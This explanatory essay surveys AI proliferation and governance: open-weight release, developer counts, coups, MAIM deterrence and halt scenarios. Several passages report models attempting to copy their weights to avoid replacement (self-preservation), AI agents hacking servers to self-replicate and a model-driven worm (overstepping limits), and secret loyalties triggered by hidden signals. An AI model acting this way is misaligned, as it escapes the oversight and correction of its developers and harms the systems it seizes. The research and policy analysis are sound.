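When a developer finds a flaw in a model it hosts, it can withdraw the model or replace the weights on its own servers, in which case customers get the corrected version the next time they use it. A developer that has published the weights can only release a better version and ask people to switch. Some people may have compressed the old version, retrained it or built it into products whose users don't know which model they are using.

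People are slow to install even free fixes for ordinary software. In 2017 WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. A fix for the flaw it exploited had been available for months, according to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Many software companies can install updates automatically, but a downloaded file of AI model weights stays the same until its holder replaces it.

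How much a warning about a flaw helps depends on whether the model's holders want the flaw corrected. Suppose 10,000 organisations hold a model and 99% of them replace it after a warning. The warning prevents most of the harm if the flaw is that the model writes insecure code. But if the model gives good advice on making a pathogen, the 100 organisations that keep the old version may include everyone who wanted that advice. A developer can therefore correct many accidental faults after release, but it has to find dangerous abilities beforehand. It is unlikely to find them all, because people keep discovering new uses for a model after its release and can give it new abilities with better tools or further training.

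Publishing a model lets outside researchers examine and repair it, even if its developer has lost interest or gone out of business. But their repairs help only the people who install them.

### AI that copies itself

An AI system might also copy itself without permission. It would have to gain control of another machine, transfer its weights and software, and start the new copy, which would then have to repeat the process. A company could not stop all the copies by switching off one data centre.

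*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Palisade Research, tested whether AI agents could break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working copy of an open-weight model there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. An open-weight Qwen model small enough to run on one data-centre chip succeeded 33% of the time. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude models copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. In a further test, a single instruction to a Qwen model in Canada produced a chain of working copies on machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

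Guan and colleagues released a worm controlled by an open-weight model on a larger, isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. In 15 week-long runs, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines. It devised an attack for each machine, whereas older worms such as WannaCry have a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by repairing the flaws they use. The new worm also ran its model on the machines it had captured, so no AI company could cut off its access to the model.

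These networks were easier targets than most company networks would be. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less alarming on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Guan and colleagues also chose not to give their worm tools for hiding, so its success is little evidence of how long it would escape notice. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several skills needed for self-replication were improving in models from 2025, but only in controlled, simplified environments.

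Self-copying AI may not need a data centre. In experiments at Anthropic, described in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a reply of 300 tokens would take about 13 minutes. In a separate test, Zhou and Freeman told AI agents to spread across eight simulated devices. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

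Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers had launched the programs themselves, told them to spread and left the target machines open without a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed", he wrote (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Zhou and Freeman acknowledged that the open access made their results an upper bound, and said "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (Saxton). The experiments are better evidence that cheap devices can run a capable model than that a model could take them over. But even a system that copied itself slowly could become a problem. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days and nobody intervened, one copy would become a million in two months.

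It is harder to establish whether models would copy themselves unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which agents ran ordinary computing services on a realistic cluster of machines, for example by balancing the load between servers. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure. This is weak evidence that the models were trying to escape, since a human engineer might also start extra copies of a program to handle a heavy load. The paper also cites an experiment by Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that their developers would replace them. That is more worrying, because copying would have helped the models avoid replacement.

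A person could deliberately release a self-copying system, so one could spread even if no model were inclined to copy itself. Published weights make this easier. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of transferring it from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. The results are improving, but Air and colleagues note that OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on its ability to self-copy, and that Anthropic has dropped this ability from those that trigger one of its higher levels of safeguards.

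### Whether powerful systems would restrain each other

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that if people lose control of AI altogether, they may be better off with several powerful systems than with one. They call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligent system shapes the future, and multipolar if several do. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler, but if many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions of AI systems, as small states do in international politics.

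This argument holds only if a small minority of aligned systems can protect people. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65%, but the chance that at least half are is only 0.16%. The systems must also be able to differ in whether they are aligned, since ten that were either all aligned or all misaligned would be no safer than one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a simple model to work out which outcome is more likely. The first system needs time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The second system starts later, by a lag *L*, and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. Both must first spend time *T* developing the ability to attack or defend. The first can attack at *T* + *A*, and the second has its defence ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. *T* is on both sides and cancels out, so the first system wins if

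*A* < *L* + *D*.

In one example, the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, so the first system almost certainly wins. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the first system has only a 0.3% chance of winning.

Having more developers makes a multipolar outcome more likely, partly because it shortens the lag between the first system and the second. The leading system also has more rivals to defeat. If it has an 80% chance of defeating each rival, and these chances are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 33% with five rivals and 11% with ten. Uncertainty about whether it is ahead also shifts a system's incentives from attack toward defense.

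The simplest version of the model assumes that both systems seek power, that the first knows it is first and always attacks, and that the second always defends. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead let each system choose whichever action has the best expected result, they still find that the first system will nearly always attack unless failure would carry a substantial penalty. People could also avoid the danger by deciding not to build such systems or by finding a reliable way to detect and disable them, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave out both options.

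The argument's main weakness is that a defence protects the AI system that prepares it, but not necessarily anyone else. Misaligned systems with different goals might all benefit from ending human oversight, and they could agree to divide the world's resources instead of fighting over them. Small states can influence larger ones because they have votes, territory or goods to offer, but it is unclear what people could offer superintelligent systems that those systems couldn't take or make themselves.

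If the systems fought, people could suffer even if neither side wanted to harm them, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that humanity might become a "civilian casualty." They say that if lasting conflict is likely enough, a single gamble on one system could be safer. They tentatively prefer the multipolar outcome but do not estimate how likely conflict is.

Their comparison also starts after the systems exist, so it leaves out how the number of developers affects each system's chance of being aligned. If competition makes developers less careful, that chance might be 10% with one developer but 2% with ten. The chance that at least one of ten independent systems is aligned would then be 18%, only a little better than 10%, and people would still have to survive among about nine unaligned systems.

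## The danger of having too few developers

Having only one AI developer could be dangerous, although each additional developer may add to the risk of losing control. The people in charge of that one developer could become more powerful than any government, and might never have to give up their power. The result could be a permanent dictatorship, even if the AI did exactly what its operators wanted.

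A monopoly need not end this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power is not by itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power would become harmful and why courts, elections and other ways of correcting it would fail.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

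Advanced AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate stops coups. If an army relies on autonomous drones and ministries rely on AI administrators, a leader needs far fewer human helpers. A president could openly order that these systems obey the president alone, perhaps claiming that a crisis made this necessary. The number of developers makes little difference to this risk. A government that buys obedient systems from ten companies faces no more human resistance than one that buys from a single company, unless some of the companies refuse to sell.

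AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Such a system would work normally almost all the time, but would subtly slant its advice in favour of a particular group, or obey that group when it gave a hidden signal. Someone at a developer could install the loyalty, and if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, those systems could pass the loyalty on. An army might adopt the system years later without knowing about the loyalty.

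More developers mean more outside experts who could discover a secret loyalty that someone had built into a model. If four rivals each had an independent 30% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would is 76%. But rivals can usually only query a model, not examine its weights, so their real chances may be much lower. Competition can also help whoever built in the loyalty, because an executive in a close race has an excuse for skipping checks.

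Finally, a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion. The number of developers matters most for this danger. If rivals are only slightly behind, other people have comparable systems to defend themselves with, and each developer has a commercial reason to sell its best model instead of hiding it. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one, and developers who were far behind would offer little protection, however many there were. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI would become a de facto world government.

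Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so the case for expecting one rests on reasoning about future systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies. A single developer could adopt all of these measures, but it would have no competitor able to check whether it followed them.

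A coup could also lead to a loss of control. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it with that power, and can't easily use other humans to keep it in check. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. Reducing the number of developers to prevent accidents could therefore bring back some of the same danger through a coup.

### Merging the Western projects

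Davidson and Hadshar had already examined the choice between one developer and several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at nearly all intellectual work. The paper considers what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. Some people propose this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a partnership of allied governments and companies that would get the most advanced chips first, and concedes that this would mean going "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

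A merger would remove most of the racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also slow several separate companies. Competition also helps safety in some ways, since companies may examine each other's products or publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

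A single American project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling American chips could speed up development, and a larger lead would let the United States pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and a government that had created it to beat China might find stopping politically harder.

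The effect of merging on theft is similarly hard to judge. Suppose a spy agency has a 50% chance of stealing a merged project's model weights. If there were instead three projects with equally good models, the agency would need to succeed only once, so each project would have to keep its chance of theft to about 21% for the overall risk to be no higher than 50%. This favours merging, but a merged project would be a more tempting target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate projects combined. Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop ordinary thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive.

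Forethought worries most about concentration of power. A merged project would have the resources of all its former rivals, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. It would be under less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also be closer to the government. A president has limited time and can oversee one project much more closely than five.

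Careful design could reduce these dangers. The government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But companies in a competitive market must sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly sells them because a rule requires it to. A sufficiently powerful project could ignore that rule or have it changed.

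Forethought's best guess is that merging would be "probably net bad", but it considers the question very uncertain and says that how well either arrangement is carried out probably matters more. The guess depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape control. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many others' estimates. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of dictatorship. If the original risk is 10%, the merger removes two points and adds three, so it does more harm than good. If the original risk is 50%, the merger removes ten points and reduces the overall risk. People who agree about a merger's effects can therefore still disagree about whether to merge, because they start from different estimates of the risk from misaligned AI.

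Forethought also assumes that only the United States and China could plausibly build AGI soon. The best open models, now mostly Chinese, are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a merged American project would still have foreign competition. That competition makes it less likely that the project could dominate the world, but it offers much less protection against a coup inside the United States, because a company in Beijing can do little to defend American courts and elections. The footnotes to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* describe an unlikely case in which a merger would spread power more widely, because a slow, bureaucratic merged project would let China keep up when separate American companies might have left it far behind.

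The industry may keep more than one developer, although some people think it will shrink to one and that the debate is therefore pointless. Rising training costs do favour fewer developers, but if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can each pay for their own training even if they split the revenue. Governments will also want to be involved for national security reasons, but they can hire contractors, as they do for fighter jets, without creating a monopoly.

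### Whether rivals would stop a power grab

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, doubt that having several developers would keep power widely distributed. They expect AI to produce enormous economic inequality even if several companies build it. They also argue that someone seeking to seize power has tools, such as extortion, that work against stronger or more numerous opponents. More developers might make a power grab less likely, but Barnett and Scher consider the net effect unclear. They rate the risk of lock-in as high if one national project leads, and still medium if private companies continue much as they do now.

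Having several developers may not be enough to prevent a coup. Rivals can stop one only if at least one of them notices it in time, is willing to resist, has comparable systems and is free to use them. A president who controls the police and the courts might coerce every domestic company at once. Five companies in one country may therefore protect people from a coup by a chief executive, but not from one by the government.

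In the comments on *Should there be just one western AI project?*, the main objection is that each new project is another chance to build a catastrophically misaligned system. A co-author replied that a single responsible developer could also rescue the rest, for example by sharing an alignment method or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training is dangerous. The critic thought a shareable alignment method was unlikely because companies guard their trade secrets. The co-author conceded that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons able to end civilisation, because one bad system could then do more harm than one good system could repair.

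They also disagreed about whether strict regulation is an alternative to merging. The critic argued that if a regulator decides who may train which models and how, development is already centralised. The author replied that what matters is whether only one project trains the most powerful models. This difference is important for the risk of a coup because a regulator can forbid dangerous training without controlling the systems that developers build, though a corrupt regulator could still use its authority to favour one company.

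Another proposal is to keep a single project but divide control within it. A reader's comment on *How powerful AIs get cheap* compares this with nuclear weapons. A government could in principle use them to blackmail its own citizens, but a small group could not easily do so because many people in the chain of command would have to take part. The comparison fails if the project replaces its engineers, guards and auditors with AI systems that obey its director, because those are the people who could refuse. To prevent this, developers would have to require human approval even where AI could do the job faster.

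### Single points of failure

Relying on one developer also creates a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disables the whole system. If every hospital and power company uses the same developer's models, one bad update or security breach can affect all of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* acknowledges the related risk that a single project may train all its models in one way and miss what other approaches would have discovered.

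Kapoor and Narayanan argue this more broadly in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and prefer to spread defences across society. In slides on *AI Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that restricting AI makes the eventual shock more sudden. A society that has relied on a monopoly may first face a powerful model when someone steals it, without having had time to improve its defences through many weaker AI-assisted attacks.

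Extra developers make the world safer only against failures that the others can make up for. When a developer goes bankrupt or suffers an outage, its customers can switch to a competitor. But competitors can't make up for a system that nobody can stop, and each extra developer is another that could create one. The single-point-of-failure argument is therefore a stronger reason for hospitals to have several suppliers than for several companies to race to build superintelligence.

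### What Waltz and Sagan disagreed about

Political scientists have had a similar debate about nuclear weapons. Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that gradual spread was better than no spread or rapid spread. If some of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack, it can punish an attacker so severely that no conquest would be worth it. Leaders do not need to be especially wise to understand this. Waltz therefore expected new nuclear states to be as cautious as the old ones, and thought nuclear weapons would discourage conventional wars too.

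Waltz did not think larger numbers were always better. He considered two superpowers safer than a larger group of great powers, because each had only one serious rival to watch and did not have to guess which alliances would hold. He expected smaller states to acquire nuclear weapons without becoming great powers. He also stressed that the weapons had spread slowly. Only seven states had acquired them in 35 years, which gave each state time to learn to live with the others.

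Scott Sagan answered him in a joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan argued that large organisations, with their own routines and interests, control nuclear weapons, so a state may not do what is rational for it. Deterrence is stable only if no state attacks a rival that is still building its first bomb, both sides have weapons that would survive an attack, and nobody sets one off by accident or without permission. Sagan thought military organisations were prone to fail at all three. Officers, for example, tend to favour decisive attacks and to see war as inevitable in the long run, which makes striking early more attractive. He expected the problem to be worse in countries where civilians have little control over the military. He compared the superpowers' survival of the Cold War to "walking across thin ice", and their success does not prove that others can do it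 safely.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) observes that Waltz bears a heavier burden of proof than Sagan, because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once. But the safest number of nuclear states still depends on how much each state's own probability of starting a nuclear war changes as the number grows, as *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) points out. If five states each have a 0.2% chance per year, the total is about 1%. Ten states would be safer only if deterrence cut each one's chance by more than half, to below 0.1%, so it isn't enough to show that each state would become more careful.

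The same test and Sagan's account of organisations both apply to AI developers. A company's owners may sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe while its teams work towards launch dates and test scores. Sagan's emphasis on outside control suggests that who supervises developers matters, as well as how many developers there are.

Waltz's optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons is much harder to apply to AI. Nuclear deterrence works because an attack is obvious and the victim can strike back. A seizure of power with AI could be gradual, and people might not recognise it until they could no longer resist. States can also keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, whereas developers use their AI systems constantly, so accidents can happen even if no developer attacks anyone. Threats of retaliation would not deter a system that had escaped its developer's control, unless it had something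 to lose. Waltz also rejected rapid spread, so even someone who accepts his view of nuclear weapons has little reason to welcome AI reaching new holders within months.

### Whether a middle number is best

If one risk rises with the number of developers and another falls, some number in between may be safest. As an invented example, suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of its AI. Suppose also that the chance of a small group seizing power is 20% divided by the number of developers, so it is 20% with one developer, 10% with two and 5% with four. For simplicity, assume the two catastrophes are independent.

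| Developers | Loss of control | Seizure of power | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 6.7% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 4.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 19.9% |

Three developers are safest in this example. In general, if *p* is each developer's risk of losing control and *c* is the risk of a power grab with one developer, the total risk for *N* developers is roughly *pN* + *c*/*N* when the risks are small. This is lowest when *N* is close to √(*c*/*p*), which is 3.2 in the example. The best number would be six if each developer's risk of losing control were 0.5%, and two if it were 5%.

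If Barnett and Scher are right to doubt that rivals restrain each other, having the safest number of developers may reduce the total risk very little. Suppose that 15 percentage points of the 20% risk of a power grab remain however many developers there are, and only the other 5 are divided by the number of developers. The total risk is then 21.6% with one developer, 20.8% with two and 21.6% with three. If instead all developers' systems would fail together or not at all, adding developers would not increase the risk of losing control, so the safest number would be as many as possible.

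An intermediate number of developers can even be the most dangerous. Suppose the risk of losing control is 2% with one developer and 10% with two or more, because a single rival is enough to start a race. Suppose also that the risk of a power grab is 20% with one or two developers, because two could easily conspire, but 5% with ten. The total risk is then 21.6% with one developer, 28% with two and 14.5% with ten. A government that moved from ten developers to two as a compromise would nearly double the risk.

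To find the real minimum, researchers would need to know how likely a typical developer is to lose control, how correlated developers' failures are, and how much each new competitor makes the others hurry. They would also need to know how much each additional developer reduces the chance of a successful coup, which depends on how close the developers are in ability and whether one government can command them all. Nobody has measured these well enough to defend a particular number. The example is more useful for checking arguments for one developer or for many, since both depend on assumptions about how the two risks change with the number of developers.

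### Few developers, many users

The number of developers does not determine how many people can use advanced AI. A single developer could sell its best model to everyone, which would give ordinary people more powerful tools and leave fewer chances of an accident in training. Ten developers could each reserve their best model for a government or their own researchers. There would be more competitors, but the public could be left with much weaker AI than a few insiders have.

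Some of Forethought's proposals use this difference. A single project could do only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would prevent a race to train the largest models without giving one company control of every product. If there were still several developers, a rule could require the leader to sell cheap access to nearly its best models. Another could require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) used for its best one. Selling the weights would limit its lead, but every buyer would be another place from which someone could steal them.

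Wide access through a hosted service also does less to prevent a coup than one might expect from the number of users, because the provider can disconnect its opponents when they most need help. The provider's control does reduce misuse, since it can refuse dangerous requests. If the model's weights are published, anyone who has them can keep using the model whatever the developer decides, including terrorists. Two or more independent providers would offer some of the same protection without publishing the weights, provided that the group seizing power could not shut them all down.

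## Proliferation in four scenarios of AI development

How much proliferation matters depends partly on what governments are trying to do. Wide access could ruin a plan to stop AI development worldwide, but a government that leaves AI to the market may welcome it. Barnett and Scher compare four ways in which governments could respond as AI becomes more powerful:

- In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and eventually use them.
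- In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of the leading developers and races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work.
- In Light-Touch, private companies stay in charge and governments interfere little.
- In Threat of Sabotage, the great powers hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any AI project that goes too far.

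Barnett and Scher favour a halt and call the other three strategies reckless, so their comparison is partly an argument for their own proposal.

### How many parties a halt needs

Barnett and Scher use "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI work everywhere. A halt would mean using the switch, possibly for decades, until researchers can show that further development is safe. They concede that a halt has too little political support today, so they ask governments to build the switch first. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want the switch, because the same powers would help against terrorists.

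Proliferation makes this harder with every new actor that can do the forbidden work. Somebody has to persuade that actor to stop, check that it has stopped, and force it to stop if it hasn't.

Barnett and Scher ask what level of proliferation would make an off switch infeasible, but they leave the question to future research. They suggest judging models by what they can do. One possible test is whether a model makes AI research five times as productive. A more direct test is whether the world could still carry out a halt if anyone could download the model.

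Capabilities matter because a model that is good at AI research puts a halt at risk even if it is useless for making weapons. If a developer published such a model's weights, a halt could become impossible even if the number of frontier developers stayed the same.

The number of parties also depends on how long the halt must last. If American companies were far ahead, the United States could pause alone and use its lead to negotiate with other countries, but if the lead were small, China would have to pause at the same time. A halt of many years would have to cover every country that could catch up. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are now four to eight months behind, so an American pause would probably use up the lead within a year. The lead might last somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on distilling American models, since they would have no new ones to copy.

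As an invented example, suppose each capable actor has a 1% chance per year of secretly breaking the halt and building a dangerous system. If these chances are independent, a halt between two actors has a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, but a halt among ten has only a 13% chance. For the ten-actor halt to be as likely to last, better monitoring would have to cut each actor's yearly chance to 0.2%. The number of actors at which a halt becomes infeasible therefore depends on how well inspectors can monitor them all and how many years researchers need to make AI safe.

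Inspectors would probably rely on tracking chips, because large numbers of them are hard to hide. But Barnett and Scher warn that the spread of chips and technical knowledge could make a long halt much harder to set up later. They also admit that the agreements to ban biological weapons and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer are imperfect precedents. Banned technologies have often had only modest short-term benefits, while AI is likely to be extremely useful to armies and businesses long before it becomes dangerous enough to stop.

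### Racing to stay ahead

In the US National Project, proliferation threatens the lead the plan depends on. The government tries to keep advanced AI away from rivals and terrorists while building AI powerful enough to give it a decisive advantage over every other country. If China steals the weights, learns the algorithms or downloads an open model that is nearly as good, the United States will have taken the risks of racing without gaining that advantage.

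Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, in roughly the order they would arise. The United States might not have a large enough lead, or terrorists and rogue states might get hold of its AI. Rivals might go to war to stop the project. Progress might stall for lack of chips or ideas. The AI might have the wrong goals, or be unable to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. Finally, the people in charge might abuse their power.

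Of the seven failures, only losing the lead and a leak to terrorists depend directly on proliferation. If each failure has an independent 10% chance, the project has a 48% chance of avoiding all seven. If perfect secrecy removed both proliferation failures, that chance would rise only to 59%. Secrecy could also make war more likely, because a rival that can't see how far the project has got may assume the worst.

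A national project would make a halt easier in one respect, because the government would have fewer American developers to stop if it concluded that the race was too dangerous. Barnett and Scher therefore want any such project to decide in advance what evidence would make it change course.

### Leaving development to companies

Under Light-Touch, AI systems proliferate widely unless someone prevents it. The government may help companies with security, but Barnett and Scher expect that, on the current course, companies will build very advanced systems before they can keep out state hackers.

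Barnett and Scher see three ways in which this scenario might still end well, and each allows a different amount of proliferation. An American company or the government could gain a decisive lead and impose rules on everyone else, which would work only if others remained far behind. Countries could agree to develop AI slowly while monitoring each other, which would work only if there were few enough developers to monitor. Or defensive technology could become so good that attackers with advanced AI did little harm. Only the last of these allows AI to spread to almost everyone. They doubt it will happen, because threats don't deter a suicidal terrorist and defenders would therefore need protection against every new weapon.

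They also doubt that Light-Touch can last, because governments will probably want more control once private companies can build systems that threaten national security. On this view, AI would spread under Light-Touch until governments chose another approach, and by then some of the alternatives may have become harder to carry out.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of Threat of Sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the logic behind nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state does not try to build superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

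The argument starts from the premise that a rival with superintelligence could either lose control of it, endangering every country, or keep control and dominate all the others. Other states would therefore have strong reasons to stop the project. They could begin by spying on its researchers, then have insiders or hackers quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, they could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with malware, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

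Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because data centres are easy targets. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. A rival could also sabotage it during construction.

MAIM depends on several assumptions besides the fear of a rival's superintelligence. States must be able to see what their rivals are doing and to disable a project in time. A state under attack must prefer stopping its project to fighting back, and dangerous AI must stay in the hands of what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls "rational actors". A terrorist group with a downloaded model has no large data centre to attack and may not care about retaliation.

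AI projects must therefore be secure enough that terrorists can't steal the weights, but open enough that rival states can watch and disrupt them. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends defences against terrorists and disloyal employees, but considers protection against the strongest states implausible. One reason is that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and removing them would drive much-needed talent abroad.

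Allowing this much spying may also mean allowing theft. An agency that can read researchers' messages and tamper with a training run may be able to copy the weights too. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes stealing weights among the methods of covert sabotage. Each theft gives another party a copy that terrorists could steal. The threat of sabotage, which is supposed to restrain the great powers, could therefore help dangerous AI spread beyond them.

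Adding capable states also weakens the arrangement. Going from two states to five raises the number of rivals each has to watch from one to four, and the total number of watching relationships from two to 20. It becomes harder to know whom to blame when a training run fails. Runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a state with four rivals might retaliate against the wrong one, or retaliate for an accident.

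Speed is another difficulty, because rivals have to notice a dangerous project and disable it before it pulls ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers a case in which AI systems do the research themselves and make it ten times faster. Two years of progress would then take about ten weeks, leaving rivals little time to detect the project, decide on a response and carry it out.

### How likely the threat is to work

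In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy divides the case for MAIM into three steps and estimates each one, using the example of China trying to stop the United States. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that set American AI back by six months or more. If those attacks happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would give way. Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as proposed.

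The same figures imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks effectively and the United States does not give way (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Not every such confrontation would become a war, but this dangerous outcome is about two-thirds as likely as MAIM working. The three estimates (70%, 60% and 60%) are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If all three were ten percentage points higher, the chance of MAIM working would be 39%, and if they were ten points lower it would be 15%.

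Delaney notes that it is hard to say when China should act. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, but the United States could expand its data centres a little at a time and never take a step that seemed worth a war. China could respond with mild attacks first, which would show where its limits were. More severe attacks could be misread, since the Americans might not be able to tell whether a long-range Chinese missile aimed at a data centre carried a nuclear warhead.

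China also has less reason to attack if it expects to catch up soon, whether through its own research or by stealing weights. Proliferation can therefore make the great powers less afraid of each other while giving terrorists more dangerous tools. As long as Chinese developers remain only months behind, China may see sabotage as an unnecessary risk. That could change quickly if automated research made the gap much larger.

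Barnett and Scher add that sabotage may eventually stop working, because each side will repair the weaknesses the other exploits. A stable standoff would still leave the danger of an accident. Even if the United States and China trusted each other not to seek domination, they might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

Countries could make the standoff safer by letting rivals inspect their data centres, or by dismantling some of them so that a secret project would take longer. The more they did this, the more the arrangement would resemble an off switch. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes joint off-switches and says that the standoff should not last for decades. But it dismisses a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armies want the abilities that would trigger one and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. The two proposals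 share many of the same mechanisms and differ mainly on whether countries will accept them without first threatening each other.

### What the ratings leave out

Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for the four catastrophes they want to avoid.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
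| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

They rate the risk of misuse as high only under Light-Touch, the one scenario in which advanced AI spreads widely. But they rate the risk of loss of control as high both under Light-Touch and in the National Project, where few people have the technology. Limiting the number of developers is therefore not enough to make AI safe, because a single project in a hurry can still build a system it can't control.

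The ratings for loss of control follow the speed of development more closely than the number of developers. They are low when development stops, medium when sabotage slows it and high when it continues at full speed. The number of developers matters mainly because it affects whether anyone can slow down.

The ratings are judgements without probabilities, and they mostly follow from how Barnett and Scher describe the scenarios. For example, they rate misuse as low in the National Project, but this holds only if the project keeps its secrets, and they list a leak to terrorists among the ways it could fail. Likewise, the risk of misuse in Threat of Sabotage is low only if its unusual security arrangements work.

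A halt gets the best ratings, but these ratings also assume that the strategy succeeds. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a disadvantage but don't adjust the ratings for it. Suppose the risk of losing control is 5% under a successful halt and 30% under Light-Touch, and that an attempted halt has a 30% chance of succeeding and otherwise leaves the world with Light-Touch. The attempt then carries a risk of 22.5%, which is still lower than the 30% risk of not trying. But someone who thinks another strategy is much more likely to work could reasonably prefer that strategy despite its worse ratings.

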